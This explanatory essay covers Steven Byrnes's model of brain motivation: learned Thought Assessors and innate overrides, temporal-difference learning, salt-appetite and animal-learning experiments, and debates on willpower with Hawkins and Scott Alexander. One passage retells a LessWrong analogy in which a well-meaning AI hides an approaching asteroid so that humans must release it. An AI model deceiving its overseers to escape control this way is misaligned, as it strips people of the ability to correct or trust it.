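This is how a circuit with no concept of money could come to favour a plan to repay a debt. Suppose a man's unpaid bills have repeatedly led to angry scenes at home, and his brainstem reacts to the raised voices. His Thought Assessors learn that thoughts about the debt tend to come before this reaction, and thoughts about being free of the debt before relief. When he thinks of a way to repay the money, the hardwired circuits receive a favourable scorecard and respond with positive valence.

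The Thought Assessors also give people some indirect control over reactions they can't produce at will. Byrnes can bring on tears by imagining kittens shivering in the rain, because one of his Thought Assessors has learned that such thoughts come before crying.

### Deferring and overriding

One Thought Assessor predicts valence. It is the critic in an actor-critic system, and it seems to be by far the largest assessor. Byrnes (2024), in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, estimates that it takes up perhaps 20% of the striatum and related structures in rodents. He calls the other assessors "visceral" predictors and estimates that each takes up a tiny fraction of one percent.

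The output of this assessor is only a guess, and the hardwired circuits determine the actual valence. If they have no better information, they defer to the guess and use it as the actual valence. They can also override it with a different value. They may do this because the brainstem directly senses something, such as pain or the sight of a snake, or because another Thought Assessor predicts something that matters in the body's current state. Byrnes suspects that the real brain often takes a weighted average of the two values. The brain can also defer on one signal while overriding another, for example by accepting the guess about valence but not the guess about goosebumps.

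A reader asked Byrnes whether, during deferral, all the information that decides which thoughts survive comes from the learned part of the brain. He answered that, within the limits of his model, it basically does. An adult choosing between two pension plans is therefore relying on a learned estimate that the hardwired circuits pass along unchanged. Innate drives still affect the choice because earlier overrides trained the estimate, but they need not add anything while the adult is choosing.

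### How value spreads backwards

Overrides happen at particular moments, such as when food reaches the mouth. The learner has to carry their effect back to the thoughts and actions that came earlier. In AI, the standard method for this is temporal-difference learning. Whenever the learner moves from one situation to the next, it changes the value of the first by

*V*(now) ← *V*(now) + α [*r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(now)].

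Here *r* is the reward received on the way, γ (gamma) is the factor that discounts later rewards, and α (alpha) sets the size of each correction. The expression in square brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better-informed one made a moment later.

In the corridor example, the cheese is in C and each step discounts value by a tenth, so γ is 0.9. The rat already values C correctly at 10, still values A and B at 0, and has an α of 0.5. It gets no reward on the way from B to C, so the error is 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and the value of B rises by half of this to 4.5. On the next run, the step from A to B has an error of 0.9 × 4.5 − 0 = 4.05, so A rises to about 2. The step into C then raises B to 6.75. With more runs, B approaches 9 and A approaches 8.1.

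Byrnes thinks the brain does something closely related. In his model, the valence assessor learns to predict what the actual valence will be a fraction of a second later. During deferral, that later valence is the assessor's own next prediction, so each prediction shifts towards the one that follows it, much as the value of B shifted towards that of C. An override supplies outside information instead, as *r* does. The match isn't exact, and Byrnes doubts that the brain discounts the future the way the formula does.

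### From a bite of cake to a plan

Byrnes's example is prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake that he ate once and has wanted again ever since. Before the first bite, he expected it to be good, but his Thought Assessors predicted only a mild reaction. When he took the bite, taste signals reached his medulla as well as his cortex. Based on the taste and his hunger, circuits in the brainstem produced a strong reaction, with salivation, hormones and high valence. The reaction was stronger than the assessors had predicted, so they adjusted. From then on, they gave a high score to any thought that activated his concept of eating this cake.

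Training has turned a hardwired response to certain tastes into a response to the world model's concept of prinsesstårta, although no part of the Steering Subsystem has acquired that concept.

To explain how liking the thought of cake can lead to getting some, Byrnes imagines a ladder of thoughts. It runs from idly musing about the cake, through considering how to get it and deciding to do so, to lifting the fork. Throughout life, thoughts near the top of such ladders have tended to come just before the imagined event happens, and thoughts lower down have tended to come before those. The valence assessor learns this general pattern early in life. Once cake is at the top of the ladder, every thought below it gains some value, and those nearest the top gain the most. A thought that moves a step closer to the cake therefore raises valence and tends to last, while returning to daydreaming lowers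 valence.

One reader objected that vividly imagining the cake must activate the concept of eating it far more strongly than looking for a cash machine on a map does, even if the cash is to buy the eggs and milk. If only activation mattered, people would fantasise and never go to the shop. Byrnes replied that people can tell fantasies from workable plans, so something in the cortex must distinguish them, and that the assessor learns to use this difference. Fantasies keep some appeal because they sometimes lead to plans. He rewrote his explanation to avoid saying exactly what the distinguishing signal is, and admits that he has no rigorous model of this step. This is the weakest part of the example. Although the learning rule explains why the thought of cake becomes attractive, the account of planning relies on a signal that nobody has identified.

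The body's current state can also interfere with a plan. Someone who feels sick may find it unpleasant to order a cake for next week, even though they know the nausea will have passed by then. The thought of ordering slightly activates the prediction of eating, and the hardwired circuits treat eating as bad during nausea. Byrnes suggests that a strong enough valence guess can outweigh this reaction, or that the person may think about being sensible and far-sighted, which is a different thought with a different scorecard.

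### Rewards that depend on the body's needs

*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* uses the term "alliesthesia" for the way that food becomes more pleasant when we are hungry, and warmth when we are cold. A reward function with a fixed number of points for each food would miss this. The neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a formula that builds it in. They treat the body as having a set point for each need, and define reward as the amount by which an event brings the body closer to its set points:

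*r* = *D*(before) − *D*(after),

where *D* is the distance between the body's state and its set points.

Suppose the set point for salt is 100 units and a rat has 60. A drink that supplies 20 units cuts the distance to the set point from 40 to 20, so the reward is 20. If the rat already has 100 units, the same drink takes it 20 units past the set point, so the reward is −20. With more than one need, *D* can be a straight-line distance. A rat that is 3 units short of water and 4 units short of salt has a distance of √(3² + 4²) = 5. Correcting the salt shortage reduces the distance to 3, so the reward is 2. The reward would be 4 if the rat were short only of salt, so an unrelated need makes the same amount of salt less rewarding.

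Keramati and Gutkin also showed that an animal that maximises this reward will keep its body close to the set points, provided that it discounts the future. If *D*₀ is the distance at the start and *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on are the later distances, the discounted rewards add up to

*D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + γ²*D*₃ + …).

The animal can't change *D*₀, so it can only get more reward by making the later distances smaller. If γ = 0.9, a rat that is 40 units short of salt gets a reward of 40 for correcting the shortage immediately and 36 for correcting it one step later. Without discounting (γ = 1), the expression in front of the brackets is zero and the rat would have no reason to hurry.

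Salt is the clearest example because it can switch from punishment to reward. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* points out that most foods still appeal to an animal that has nearly enough, although eating too much can cause discomfort. In the experiments in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, rats normally drank little of a salty solution, and tasting it lowered the activity of their dopamine neurons below its usual level. After the experimenters depleted the rats' sodium, they drank the solution eagerly, and the same neurons responded with peaks larger than those previously seen for sugar. These neurons supply the striatum's dopamine, so this is good evidence that the reward for a taste depends on the body's current state.

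The formula gives the reward for salt that has reached the tongue. It doesn't explain how a salt-deprived animal could want salt that it expects but hasn't yet tasted.

### When a hated cue becomes attractive

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, studied this with twelve rats that had never been short of salt. From time to time, a metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and a tube then squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. The rats gaped in disgust. A second lever, on the opposite wall, was followed by sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

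The experimenters then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe salt shortage. The next day they presented the levers without any water. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, sniffed and gnawed it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They had only ever found the salt solution disgusting. Their response to the sugar lever hardly changed, and they still ignored the third lever, so the drugs hadn't simply made them more excitable. Several days later, when their salt levels were back to normal, the rats were much less attracted to the salt lever.

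A simple temporal-difference learner would not behave like this. If its value for the salt lever was −5 on the night of the injections, it would still be −5 the next morning, and would rise only after the rat had tasted the salt and enjoyed it. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the brain recalculates how much the animal wants something when the cue appears. They use a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009), which adds the logarithm of a factor κ (kappa) to the learned reward. In the state the animal was in when it learned, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so a learned reward of −2 remains −2. If a salt shortage raises κ until its logarithm is 5, the result is +3. This describes the reversal, but κ would have to be specific to salt, since the sugar lever became no more attractive. The formula also doesn't identify the circuit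 responsible.

Byrnes explains the reversal as an override. When the lever comes out, the valence assessor predicts that something bad is about to happen, while another assessor predicts the taste of salt, as it did on every earlier day. The Steering Subsystem has an innate rule that tasting salt is good for a salt-deprived animal, so it overrides the first prediction and produces positive valence. Relying on learning for this rule would be dangerous, because a severe salt shortage can be fatal.

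Other rats failed to make an apparently similar inference. The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine described an experiment in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and to pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, as if they didn't know that sugar water would be especially good for a thirsty rat. Only rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty preferred the lever.

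Byrnes thinks timing explains most of the difference. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the squirt came just as it withdrew. The thirsty rats had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap before they could drink. He proposes that visceral predictions, such as the expectation of a particular taste, fade quickly as an outcome gets further away in time, while predictions of valence extend much further ahead. The thought of pressing the lever would therefore carry a learned valence, but no prediction of drinking for an innate rule about thirst to act on.

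Some of Balleine's other results support this. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry still pressed it often when full, but they seldom went on to open the flap. Rats that had learned while full pressed the lever slowly when hungry, but opened the flap often. The change in hunger immediately affected the last step, opening the flap, but affected the earlier lever press only after further experience. Something similar happened to Dickinson in Sicily, where he ate watermelon one afternoon and was sick that evening from too much wine. The next morning he happily set off to find more watermelon, and felt nauseous only when he was close to the stalls. Byrnes later added that this contrast is too simple for humans, because after a second bad experience even the distant idea of watermelon might make a person nauseous.

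A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and colleagues is an apparent counterexample, because salt-deprived rats immediately pressed a lever more, even though the drink had been several steps away. The lever had opened the door to salt water for some rats and to plain water for others, whose salt door opened by itself. Both groups pressed equally often. Byrnes infers that the rats expected salt because they were in the cage where they used to get it. This expectation made whatever they thought of doing seem promising, and the lever was an obvious thing to try.

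The salt experiment shows that a cue can become attractive before the animal has had any good experience of what the cue predicts, but it doesn't prove that an override by the hypothalamus or brainstem is the cause. Byrnes suggests that the rats may sometimes have been slightly short of salt while growing up, and that their ordinary feed probably tasted slightly salty. The valence assessor could then have learned that salt is good at such times and applied this to a much stronger solution. He considers this less likely than an override but worth testing. A better test would control the rats' salt levels precisely from birth.

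### When an innate response defeats learning

If hardwired circuits can replace a learned verdict, they should sometimes do so when the learned verdict is right. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, put hungry young chicks in a situation where this could happen, because they had to walk away from food to reach it. Each chick stood in a straight runway with a food cup that moved in the same direction as the chick and twice as far. Suppose the cup is 10 centimetres ahead. If the chick walks 5 centimetres towards it, the cup moves 10 centimetres away and ends up 15 centimetres ahead. If the chick instead walks 10 centimetres away from the cup, the cup follows for 20 centimetres and reaches the chick.

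Twenty chicks faced this problem in ten trials a day for ten days. For half of them only the cup moved, and for the other half the walls they could see moved with it. The first group reached the cup on 35% of trials and the second on 22%. For twenty other chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking towards it for longer than usual. Their success rates were 99% and 94%. The chicks' difficulty was therefore having to reverse their approach, rather than the cup's movement. With the machinery switched off, all the groups succeeded on at least 96% of trials.

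Nearly all of the chicks that saw only the cup move learned to head for a piece of glitter tape that marked the right spot on the wall, and at some point got the food several times in a row. Then they began turning towards the cup too early, which sent it racing away, and their performance got worse. One chick in the other group avoided this problem by moving sideways with its head up, watching the tape above the cup instead of the cup itself. It succeeded on all but 6 of its last 60 trials. But whenever it stopped in the wrong place and lowered its head to the food, it chased the cup like the others.

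Hershberger takes the results as support for William Powers's theory that animals act to bring what they perceive closer to what they intend to perceive. He doesn't describe them as a hardwired circuit overruling a learned plan. On this view, a chick chooses which object should get bigger in its field of vision, and its muscles then work automatically to reduce the difference between what it sees and what it intends to see. Reversing the effect of movement makes this process increase errors instead of correcting them. The experiment is good evidence that chicks have a way of approaching food that ten days of failure can barely change. It is weaker evidence that innate circuits gave the wrong plan a high valence, because the fault may lie in how the chick carries out its plan.

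Pigeons make a similar mistake with a much simpler device. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* recounts how Brown and Jenkins lit a small disc, called a key, shortly before giving pigeons grain. The birds got the grain whatever they did, but 68 of 70 pecked the key at least once in 160 trials, and most began between the 20th and 40th. Another experiment suggests that this pecking is an innate reaction to expected food. The experimenters force-fed newly hatched chicks so that they could never peck at food or water. The chicks still made feeding movements at a lit key that came before food, and drinking movements at one that came before water.

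Williams and Williams then withheld food on any trial in which a pigeon pecked the lit key. Most of their pigeons kept pecking anyway. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* reports that only one bird collected more than 90% of the available food. The paper reproduces the behaviour with a computer model that combines two learning systems. Simulated pigeons that keep pecking lose almost half of the 50 possible rewards in each session. With different settings, the model reproduces the behaviour of the one successful bird.

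Animal trainers have met the same problem outside the laboratory. *Animal emotion* describes how natural feeding behaviour kept disrupting the tricks that trainers taught several species, including raccoons, for shows and advertisements. It also warns that researchers often can't tell whether an animal is acting because of past rewards or reacting automatically to a cue, and that many actions may involve both.

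Byrnes also distinguishes voluntary actions, which an animal performs only if the idea of performing them has positive valence, from involuntary ones, which can happen regardless of valence. The pigeons' pecking could be either. The expectation of grain might make the thought of pecking seem good, an override like the one in the salt experiment. Or the prediction might trigger the peck directly, as the thought of shivering kittens triggers tears. Both explanations require a learned prediction and an innate response to it, so the pigeons' behavior supports the general design but doesn't show that valence causes the pecking.

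### Is this reinforcement learning?

Some neuroscientists object to describing the brain in terms of "reward" and "reinforcement learning". Eli Sennesh, who has argued the point with Byrnes, objects that "reward" suggests something in the environment, when the brain has to construct the signal internally. Sennesh also objects that "reinforcement learning" suggests that the brain maximises a sum of future rewards in which each step of delay reduces a reward by the same proportion.

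Byrnes largely accepts both points. He adds that textbooks usually make reward depend only on the situation and the action, whereas in his model it also depends on what the animal is thinking. He concedes that the brain might not count as a reinforcement learner by the textbook definition. But psychologists used the term "reinforcement learning" before AI researchers did, for the kind of learning Edward Thorndike described in 1898, in which actions become more frequent after good results and less frequent after bad ones. For example, a child who touches a hot stove probably won't do it again. Byrnes also says that if someone published the brain's algorithm as software, AI researchers would call it reinforcement learning.

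This answer justifies the name, but the definition is broad enough to include decapitated cockroaches and locusts, which also learn from consequences. In one experiment, one animal's leg received a shock whenever it extended far enough to touch salt water, and another animal's leg received the same shocks whatever its position. Afterwards, the first leg bent out of the way more often than the second. The brain could therefore do reinforcement learning in this sense with or without a critic, a world model or Thought Assessors.

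Other theories don't use rewards. The commenter who told Turner about the older control circuits favours predictive processing, in which the brain constantly predicts its own sensations and acts to make the predictions come true. Genes would fix a prediction such as "not hungry", and the animal would eat to fulfil it. Powers's theory about intended perceptions is similar. For needs like salt, these theories may be closer to reinforcement learning than their vocabulary suggests, because Keramati and Gutkin showed that maximising one kind of reward is the same as staying close to a set point.

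A more specific objection could come from the salt experiment, which Robinson and Berridge present as evidence against theories in which a cue's appeal comes only from past rewards. The result does count against a learner that stores a value for each cue and changes it only after new experience. It doesn't count against Byrnes's model, because the stored value there is only a guess, which an innate rule can replace as soon as the body's needs change.

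## Why people feel torn: brainstem against cortex, or drive against drive

Choosing between staying on the couch and going to the gym doesn't feel like comparing two valences. Most people would say that they want to be fit and that laziness gets in the way, as if only the wish to be fit were their own. A wish is "ego-syntonic" if it feels like one's own and "ego-dystonic" if it feels like an intruding urge. An account of inner conflict has to explain this difference as well as the eventual choice.

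### The cortex as the better self

In *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins treats the feeling of being torn as a real conflict between the neocortex and the old brain. He identifies "we" with the model of ourselves that the neocortex has learned, and says we live in a body mostly under the control of "an ignorant brute, the old brain". In his view, we can use our intelligence to imagine a better future, but the old brain's urges could ruin it. He devotes a subsection to how the neocortex can thwart the old brain, and clearly hopes it will.

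A 2017 post on the forum LessWrong retells this as a story about AI safety, in which the cortex is the AI and an older "monkey brain" is the overseer that has to control it. At first, the monkey brain used the cortex only as a tool for particular tasks. As the cortex proved useful, it gained more freedom, which the post calls willpower. The post compares this freedom to a blank cheque from people who don't understand what their AI is doing but like the results.

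When the monkey brain blocks an action the cortex favours, the result is akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement, and the cortex looks for a way around this. Someone who keeps putting off the gym might pay in advance for a training course because they will hate to waste the money. The post likens this to a well-meaning AI that hides an approaching asteroid until humans must either release the AI or die. On this view, evolution has already solved the alignment problem, though imperfectly, because the cortex still mostly serves the older brain's needs.

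Besides the feeling of being torn, two observations fit the view that long-term aims come from the cortex. Damage to the prefrontal cortex, the part behind the forehead, often makes people worse at planning and more easily swayed by immediate rewards. Humans also save for retirement, while as of 2004 researchers had not seen any other primate wait more than a few minutes for a reward, apart from instinctive behaviour. But we would expect the same if the cortex only supplied the predictions that let a distant reward compete with an immediate one, so these observations don't show where the aims come from.

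People also differ in which side they identify with. One reader of the LessWrong post identified with their urges and distrusted their explicit goals, many of which they thought were probably for show. This would be hard to explain if the sense of "me" simply reflected what the cortex wants. Another reader gave the example of a heroin addict who uses careful reasoning to justify another dose, which shows that intelligent planning can serve an urge as well as oppose one.

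### A model without goals

In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes points out that two chapters of Hawkins's book contradict each other. In chapter 10, the neocortex learns a model of the world that has "no goals or values" by itself. In chapter 16, "we" are part of this model, and we fear that the old brain will spoil the better future we long for, even though a model with no goals can't long for anything.

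Hawkins's own example of motivation supports Byrnes. Hawkins imagines a hungry old brain asking the neocortex for food. The neocortex calmly reports two places to look, one along a river and the other across a field where tigers live. The old brain releases stress hormones at the word "tiger", which in effect tells the neocortex to drop the field plan. The neocortex supplies the options, and the old brain supplies both the hunger and the fear. The story doesn't explain how the neocortex could come to want something the old brain doesn't.

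Byrnes has several further arguments that every motive comes ultimately from innate drives. One starts by asking why someone cares about freedom but not about ironing the wrinkles out of banknotes. If they care about freedom because it leads to something else, we can ask why they care about that. The answers have to end with something that just feels good or bad, and Byrnes thinks only an innate drive can supply that feeling. He also appeals to Hume's law, which says that facts about what is the case cannot by themselves establish what ought to be. A cortex that only learned to predict its sensory input would know such facts but have no reason to prefer one outcome to another.

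Another argument comes from AI. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan, would act at random forever if its reward were always zero. It would never develop a goal such as fighting for justice. This shows that one kind of model-based learner gets its goals from its reward function, but someone who doubts that the brain is this kind of learner could accept the example and still reject the conclusion about the brain.

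The evidence from rodents is more direct. Besides the circuits for aggression and company, researchers have found groups of cells in the hypothalamus that control parenting, so some hardwired urges are neither selfish nor violent. Byrnes expects similar circuits to underlie both a mouse's need for touch and a person's desire for justice, but this is a much larger inference, and he has not demonstrated it.

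A defender of Hawkins could say that the cortex acquires goals rather than starting with its own. Byrnes's model leaves room for this. The appeal of being healthy could be a learned guess that the hardwired circuits accept, while tiredness makes them override the guess about going to the gym. The conflict at that moment would be between something learned and something innate. Byrnes would answer that innate rewards trained the guess, perhaps through years of praise and admiration. So the strongest version of Hawkins's account may agree with Byrnes's about what happens on the couch, and differ only on whether a learned value should still be attributed to the drives that trained it.

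### Two drives in one machine

Someone who is both very hungry and very sleepy has to choose between eating and napping. The two drives favour different actions, and one of them wins. Nobody thinks that hunger is the person's true self and sleepiness an enemy. In Byrnes's account, the conflict over the gym is basically the same, although one of the drives behind it is harder to identify.

Byrnes also denies that either subsystem is an agent, and compares the two to gears in a single machine. The cortex can't pursue a thought that the hardwired circuits reject, and those circuits don't understand the world or plan for the future.

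His test case is the thought "I am going to surgically alter my own Steering Subsystem." The hardwired circuits could well give this thought a strongly positive valence. The plan would then go ahead because of the brainstem's own response. The cortex would not have outwitted the brainstem, because the brainstem has no desire to remain unaltered.

### The gym example in numbers

If both wishes depend on the same circuits, something else must explain why a person seems to argue with themselves. Byrnes proposed in a 2021 essay that the hardwired circuits respond to thoughts, not to actions or actual futures, so the same trip to the gym can have different valences depending on how the person thinks about it.

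Suppose the valences are as follows. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity the valence of a combined thought is the sum of its parts' valences.

| Thought | When rested | When tired |
|---|---|---|
| "I will stay on the couch" | +1 | +1 |
| "I will go to the gym" | −6 | −10 |
| "I will be healthy" | +8 | +8 |
| "I will go to the gym and so be healthy" | +2 | −2 |

A rested person who thinks only about going to the gym will stay on the couch, because going has a valence of −6 and staying has a valence of +1. If they think of the trip as a way to become healthy, its valence is +2 and they go. The cortex produced the more attractive version of the thought, so in a sense it is responsible for the decision. But the hardwired circuits still made exercise unattractive and health attractive, and they let the person act on the combined thought.

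When the person is tired, the combined thought has a valence of −2 and no longer beats staying on the couch. But the thought of being healthy is as attractive as before, so the cortex keeps returning to it and searching for a way to make it come true. The person can't get healthy without leaving the couch, but they could add other attractive ideas to the plan. The thought of being someone who keeps commitments might add 1.5, and the thought of impressing friends might add 1. The total is now +0.5, still slightly worse than staying put. Going with a friend might add another 1, and the new total of +1.5 would get them off the couch.

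Byrnes thinks this search is much of what we call willpower. In his account, the brainstem is responsible for both sides of the conflict, even though it feels as if the cortex wants to be healthy and the brainstem wants to stay on the couch. The brainstem makes health attractive, which keeps the search going, but it also makes exertion unattractive, which makes the search fail.

Pairing exercise with health makes exercise more appealing but health less appealing, because the brain learns that being healthy involves a lot of tiring work. Suppose that after each trip the valence of "I will be healthy" moves a tenth of the way towards that of the combined thought. For the rested person, the first trip lowers it from 8 to 8 + 0.1 × (2 − 8) = 7.4, which leaves the combined thought at +1.4. The second trip lowers it to 6.8, which leaves the combined thought at +0.8. This is below the couch's +1,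 so the person doesn't make a third trip unless they find a new way to think about it or something good, such as a compliment, restores the appeal of health.

This would explain why nobody can get through 500 unpleasant tasks by telling themselves each time that they are the kind of person who follows through. Each task makes the idea less attractive, until it can't motivate the next one. A reader of Byrnes's essay had noticed the same thing with music. A song they associated with good experiences made studying easier for a while, then lost its effect and eventually became as unpleasant as the work.

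### Why honourable aims get longer searches

So far, nothing in this account favours the gym over the couch. Imagine that the person has decided to exercise, but the gym doesn't open for ten minutes. While waiting, they think how nice it would be to stay at home. They look for more reasons to do so, such as the risk of dropping a weight on their foot or having to talk to Tony, whom they dislike, at the entrance. If these reasons don't change the plan, it should feel as though the cortex wants the couch and the brainstem wants health. This does happen, but Byrnes thinks the opposite experience is much more common.

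He attributes the difference to what happens when a person keeps thinking about each aim. Someone late for an appointment might briefly wonder whether they could stop for some candy. To work out how, they have to keep the idea of eating candy in mind, which brings up thoughts such as a broken promise to themselves or trousers that won't fit. These thoughts have negative valence, so the person almost immediately stops looking for a way. The idea of being healthy mostly brings up other pleasant ideas, so a person can keep looking for a way to achieve it until they succeed or get frustrated. When people try to remember struggling to make themselves do something, they remember these longer searches.

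Some of the most important follow-on thoughts are about oneself. Eating candy involves certain actions and tastes, and the idea of it can be attractive. The idea of having eaten candy can still be unattractive, since it is a fact about oneself that one will remember and may have to admit or lie about. Many people have the opposite reaction to homework, because they dislike doing it but like to think of themselves as people who do.

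The addict who plans carefully for the next dose seems to be an exception, because the search for a plan can be long even if the addict is ashamed of it. Byrnes's reply to another reader, about smoking, suggests an explanation. A craving heavily penalises every plan that doesn't lead to a cigarette, and it may also keep forcing attention onto the unpleasant sensation of not smoking. The search could then continue even when thinking about the result is unpleasant. If this plausible explanation is right, honourable aims get longer searches only on average, and the feeling of struggle doesn't always come from a search for better reasons.

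### The hunger striker

A harder case is a prisoner on hunger strike for freedom. Byrnes says that the desire for freedom comes from innate drives, just as hunger does, although it seems to come from reason or the person's best self. In his account, these drives compete, and the result determines whether the prisoner eats or continues the strike. He recognises that he must then explain three things.

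The first question is which innate drive could make anyone care so much about freedom. Byrnes generally traces such motives to social drives, like the desire to be respected by people one admires. He admitted in 2021 that he had no satisfying account of how social drives work in the brain. Without one, his claim about the hunger striker rests on his general theory rather than on observation.

The second is why the contest is so unequal. Two hardwired drives should be equally short-sighted, and hunger and sleepiness do compete on even terms. But the prisoner uses much more foresight in pursuing freedom than in satisfying hunger. If the prisoner makes a public vow or asks a friend to take the food away, it will almost certainly be to continue the strike.

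Byrnes has changed his answer several times, most recently in June 2026. He now says that people strongly associate thinking about themselves with thinking about how they look to others. To constrain their future behavior, they have to think about themselves and what they will do later. That makes them think about how others would see them, which triggers social drives such as pride but not drives such as hunger. Social drives therefore have an unusually large influence on plans that require self-awareness and foresight. This is more specific than the 2021 explanation, in which people would search at length for ways to achieve any aim with attractive consequences, but the two are compatible.

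The newer answer also predicts that people will restrict their own future choices mainly for aims they would be proud for others to know about. Someone who arranges a secret affair and makes sure they can't back out would be a counterexample, unless part of them is proud of it. Nobody seems to have measured how common such cases are.

The third is why the desire for freedom feels more like part of the person than hunger does. Byrnes argues that "me" and "my urges" are concepts in a learned world model, like "debt" or "cake". People don't learn these concepts by observing their own neuroanatomy, so there is no reason to expect them to match the Learning and Steering Subsystems. Two people can learn different boundaries between "me" and "my urges", which is consistent with the LessWrong reader who identified with their urges.

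A reader of Byrnes's review of Hawkins suggested that people can simulate other people, as they do in dreams, and that one's own identity may also be a learned simulation. For example, someone who worried about climate change from a young age may not want children because having them would be out of character. Byrnes agreed that such a person might both want children and like the thought of being someone who doesn't want them. But he insisted that the second motive, like the first, needs an innate drive to make it attractive.

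He also thinks people have a reason to prefer the brainstem-against-cortex account. They are happy to blame their brainstem for overeating, but would be insulted if someone said it was also why they delighted their closest friends.

### Scott Alexander's objections

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had published his own theory of willpower, in which base and noble motives differ in kind. In a discussion with Byrnes, he gave several reasons to keep this distinction.

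One was that drugs seem to affect the two kinds of motive differently. Stimulants make it easier for Alexander to do the noble thing, while alcohol, illness, stress and tiredness make it harder. This suggested to him that the two kinds come from different parts of the brain, and that a drug can strengthen one part relative to the other.

Byrnes replied that the brainstem penalises any plan that requires concentration, much as it penalises physical exertion, and that the penalty grows with tiredness. This affects willpower in two ways, because homework and exercise take effort, and so does searching for a better way to think about them. Stimulants would reduce the penalty. A drunk person might be unable to concentrate, whatever their motives.

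This reply shows that the drugs' effects don't prove Alexander's theory, but Byrnes offers no independent evidence for the penalty and says he has no idea why it evolved. An experiment could test which explanation is right. If Byrnes is, stimulants should help as much with base aims that require concentration, such as planning a theft or winning a video game late at night, as with noble ones, whereas Alexander's theory implies that they should mainly help with noble ones.

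Alexander also doubted that thoughts of the gym are more pleasant than thoughts of bed. His own thoughts about exercise were more like a reluctant admission that he would get fat without it. Byrnes asked why he would then ever go. He argued that something about going must have been more attractive than staying in bed, or at least less unattractive, once Alexander considered all the consequences.

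This reply is the weakest because, if the thought behind an action is by definition the one with the higher valence, no choice could count against the theory. Another reader suspected that extreme thirst could make someone betray a friend more easily than any social need could. Byrnes gave much the same reply, saying that the stronger desire is whichever one has more influence on thought and behaviour at the time. To make this testable, researchers would need to measure valence independently of people's behaviour.

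Byrnes's reply about animal drives is more successful. Alexander argued that hunger is much the same in people and lizards, and that we know the hypothalamus controls it, so it should differ in kind from motives that lizards lack. Byrnes answered that wanting respect from people we respect is also an animal instinct, though not one that lizards have. The mouse experiments on loneliness support him, because they found a social need that is based in the same part of the brain as hunger and regulated in a similar way.

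Alexander next pointed out that eating candy is rewarding within seconds, while going to the gym may not lead to anything good for months, if ever. Byrnes replied that imagination and memory can link an action to a distant reward. Someone at the gym can imagine their friends admiring their muscles two months from now. When the compliment eventually arrives, they can remember how they earned it, and the thought of the gym gains value. This explains how a distant reward could motivate someone, and AI uses value functions to solve the same problem. But Byrnes's account relies on social drives that he couldn't yet explain.

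Fear of flying was another of Alexander's examples. A person can know that planes are safe and still be terrified, which looks like a failure of communication between a higher system and a lower one. Byrnes attributes the fear to one of the Thought Assessors, probably in the amygdala, which predicts mortal danger whenever the person thinks about boarding a plane. The person can't change this prediction at will, but repeated safe experience can change it, which is how exposure therapy works. This reply succeeds, and it keeps part of Alexander's idea, since the fear does come from a separate and simpler predictor. But that predictor is learned, so the conflict isn't between the cortex and the brainstem's innate fears.

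Alexander's best example was an itch during meditation. He had no sense of looking for new ways to think about scratching, but felt as though one part of his brain was urging him to scratch while another was trying to resist, long after he had run out of reasons. Byrnes replied that itches, pain and sudden noises are special because the brainstem detects them directly and forces the cortex to attend to them, possibly with the chemical messenger acetylcholine, making it hard to keep thinking about anything else. Resisting an itch feels like effort because it takes concentration and is constantly unpleasant.

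He then imagined that scratching the itch made your whole body hurt for thirty seconds, after which the itch returned. You would need the same effort not to scratch, though your only aim would be to avoid pain. This is a strong argument that the feeling of willpower doesn't require a noble motive. However, Byrnes has also conceded that the hardwired part can seize a person's attention against their wishes, which is close to what Hawkins describes. The itch example supports Byrnes's view that both motives come from innate drives, but it also shows that the search for better reasons is only one form of willpower.

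### One value signal or two?

Economists and neuroscientists have studied a similar disagreement by scanning people's brains while they choose between a small reward soon and a larger one later. *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* describes a 2004 study by Samuel McClure, David Laibson, George Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen as the first to use brain imaging on this kind of choice.

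They started from a puzzle about patience. Many people would take $10 today over $11 tomorrow, but would choose $11 in a year and a day over $10 in a year. One formula for this gives a reward of size *u* its full value if it is available now, and a value of

β × δ^*t* × *u*

if it comes after a delay of *t*. Here δ (delta) discounts each step of delay equally, and β (beta) is an extra discount on everything that isn't immediate. Suppose β is 0.8 and δ is so close to 1 that we can ignore it. Then $11 tomorrow is worth $8.80 today, less than the $10. If both rewards are a year away, β applies to both, and $8.80 beats $8. McClure and colleagues proposed that the two parts of the formula reflect two systems in the brain, an impatient limbic one behind β and a patient one in the lateral (outer) prefrontal cortex and related areas behind δ.

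According to Diagnostic Imaging, 14 volunteers chose between gift certificates worth $5 to $40. The smaller certificate was available that day, in two weeks or in a month, and the larger one at least two weeks later. Each volunteer actually received one of their choices. Four regions were more active when one of the options was available that day: the ventral striatum (the lower part of the striatum), the medial orbitofrontal cortex, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex. Lateral prefrontal and parietal areas were equally active whatever the delay, and more active when the choice was difficult. When volunteers turned down a same-day reward for a later one, these lateral areas were more active than the other four regions. When they took the same-day reward, the two groups were about equally active.

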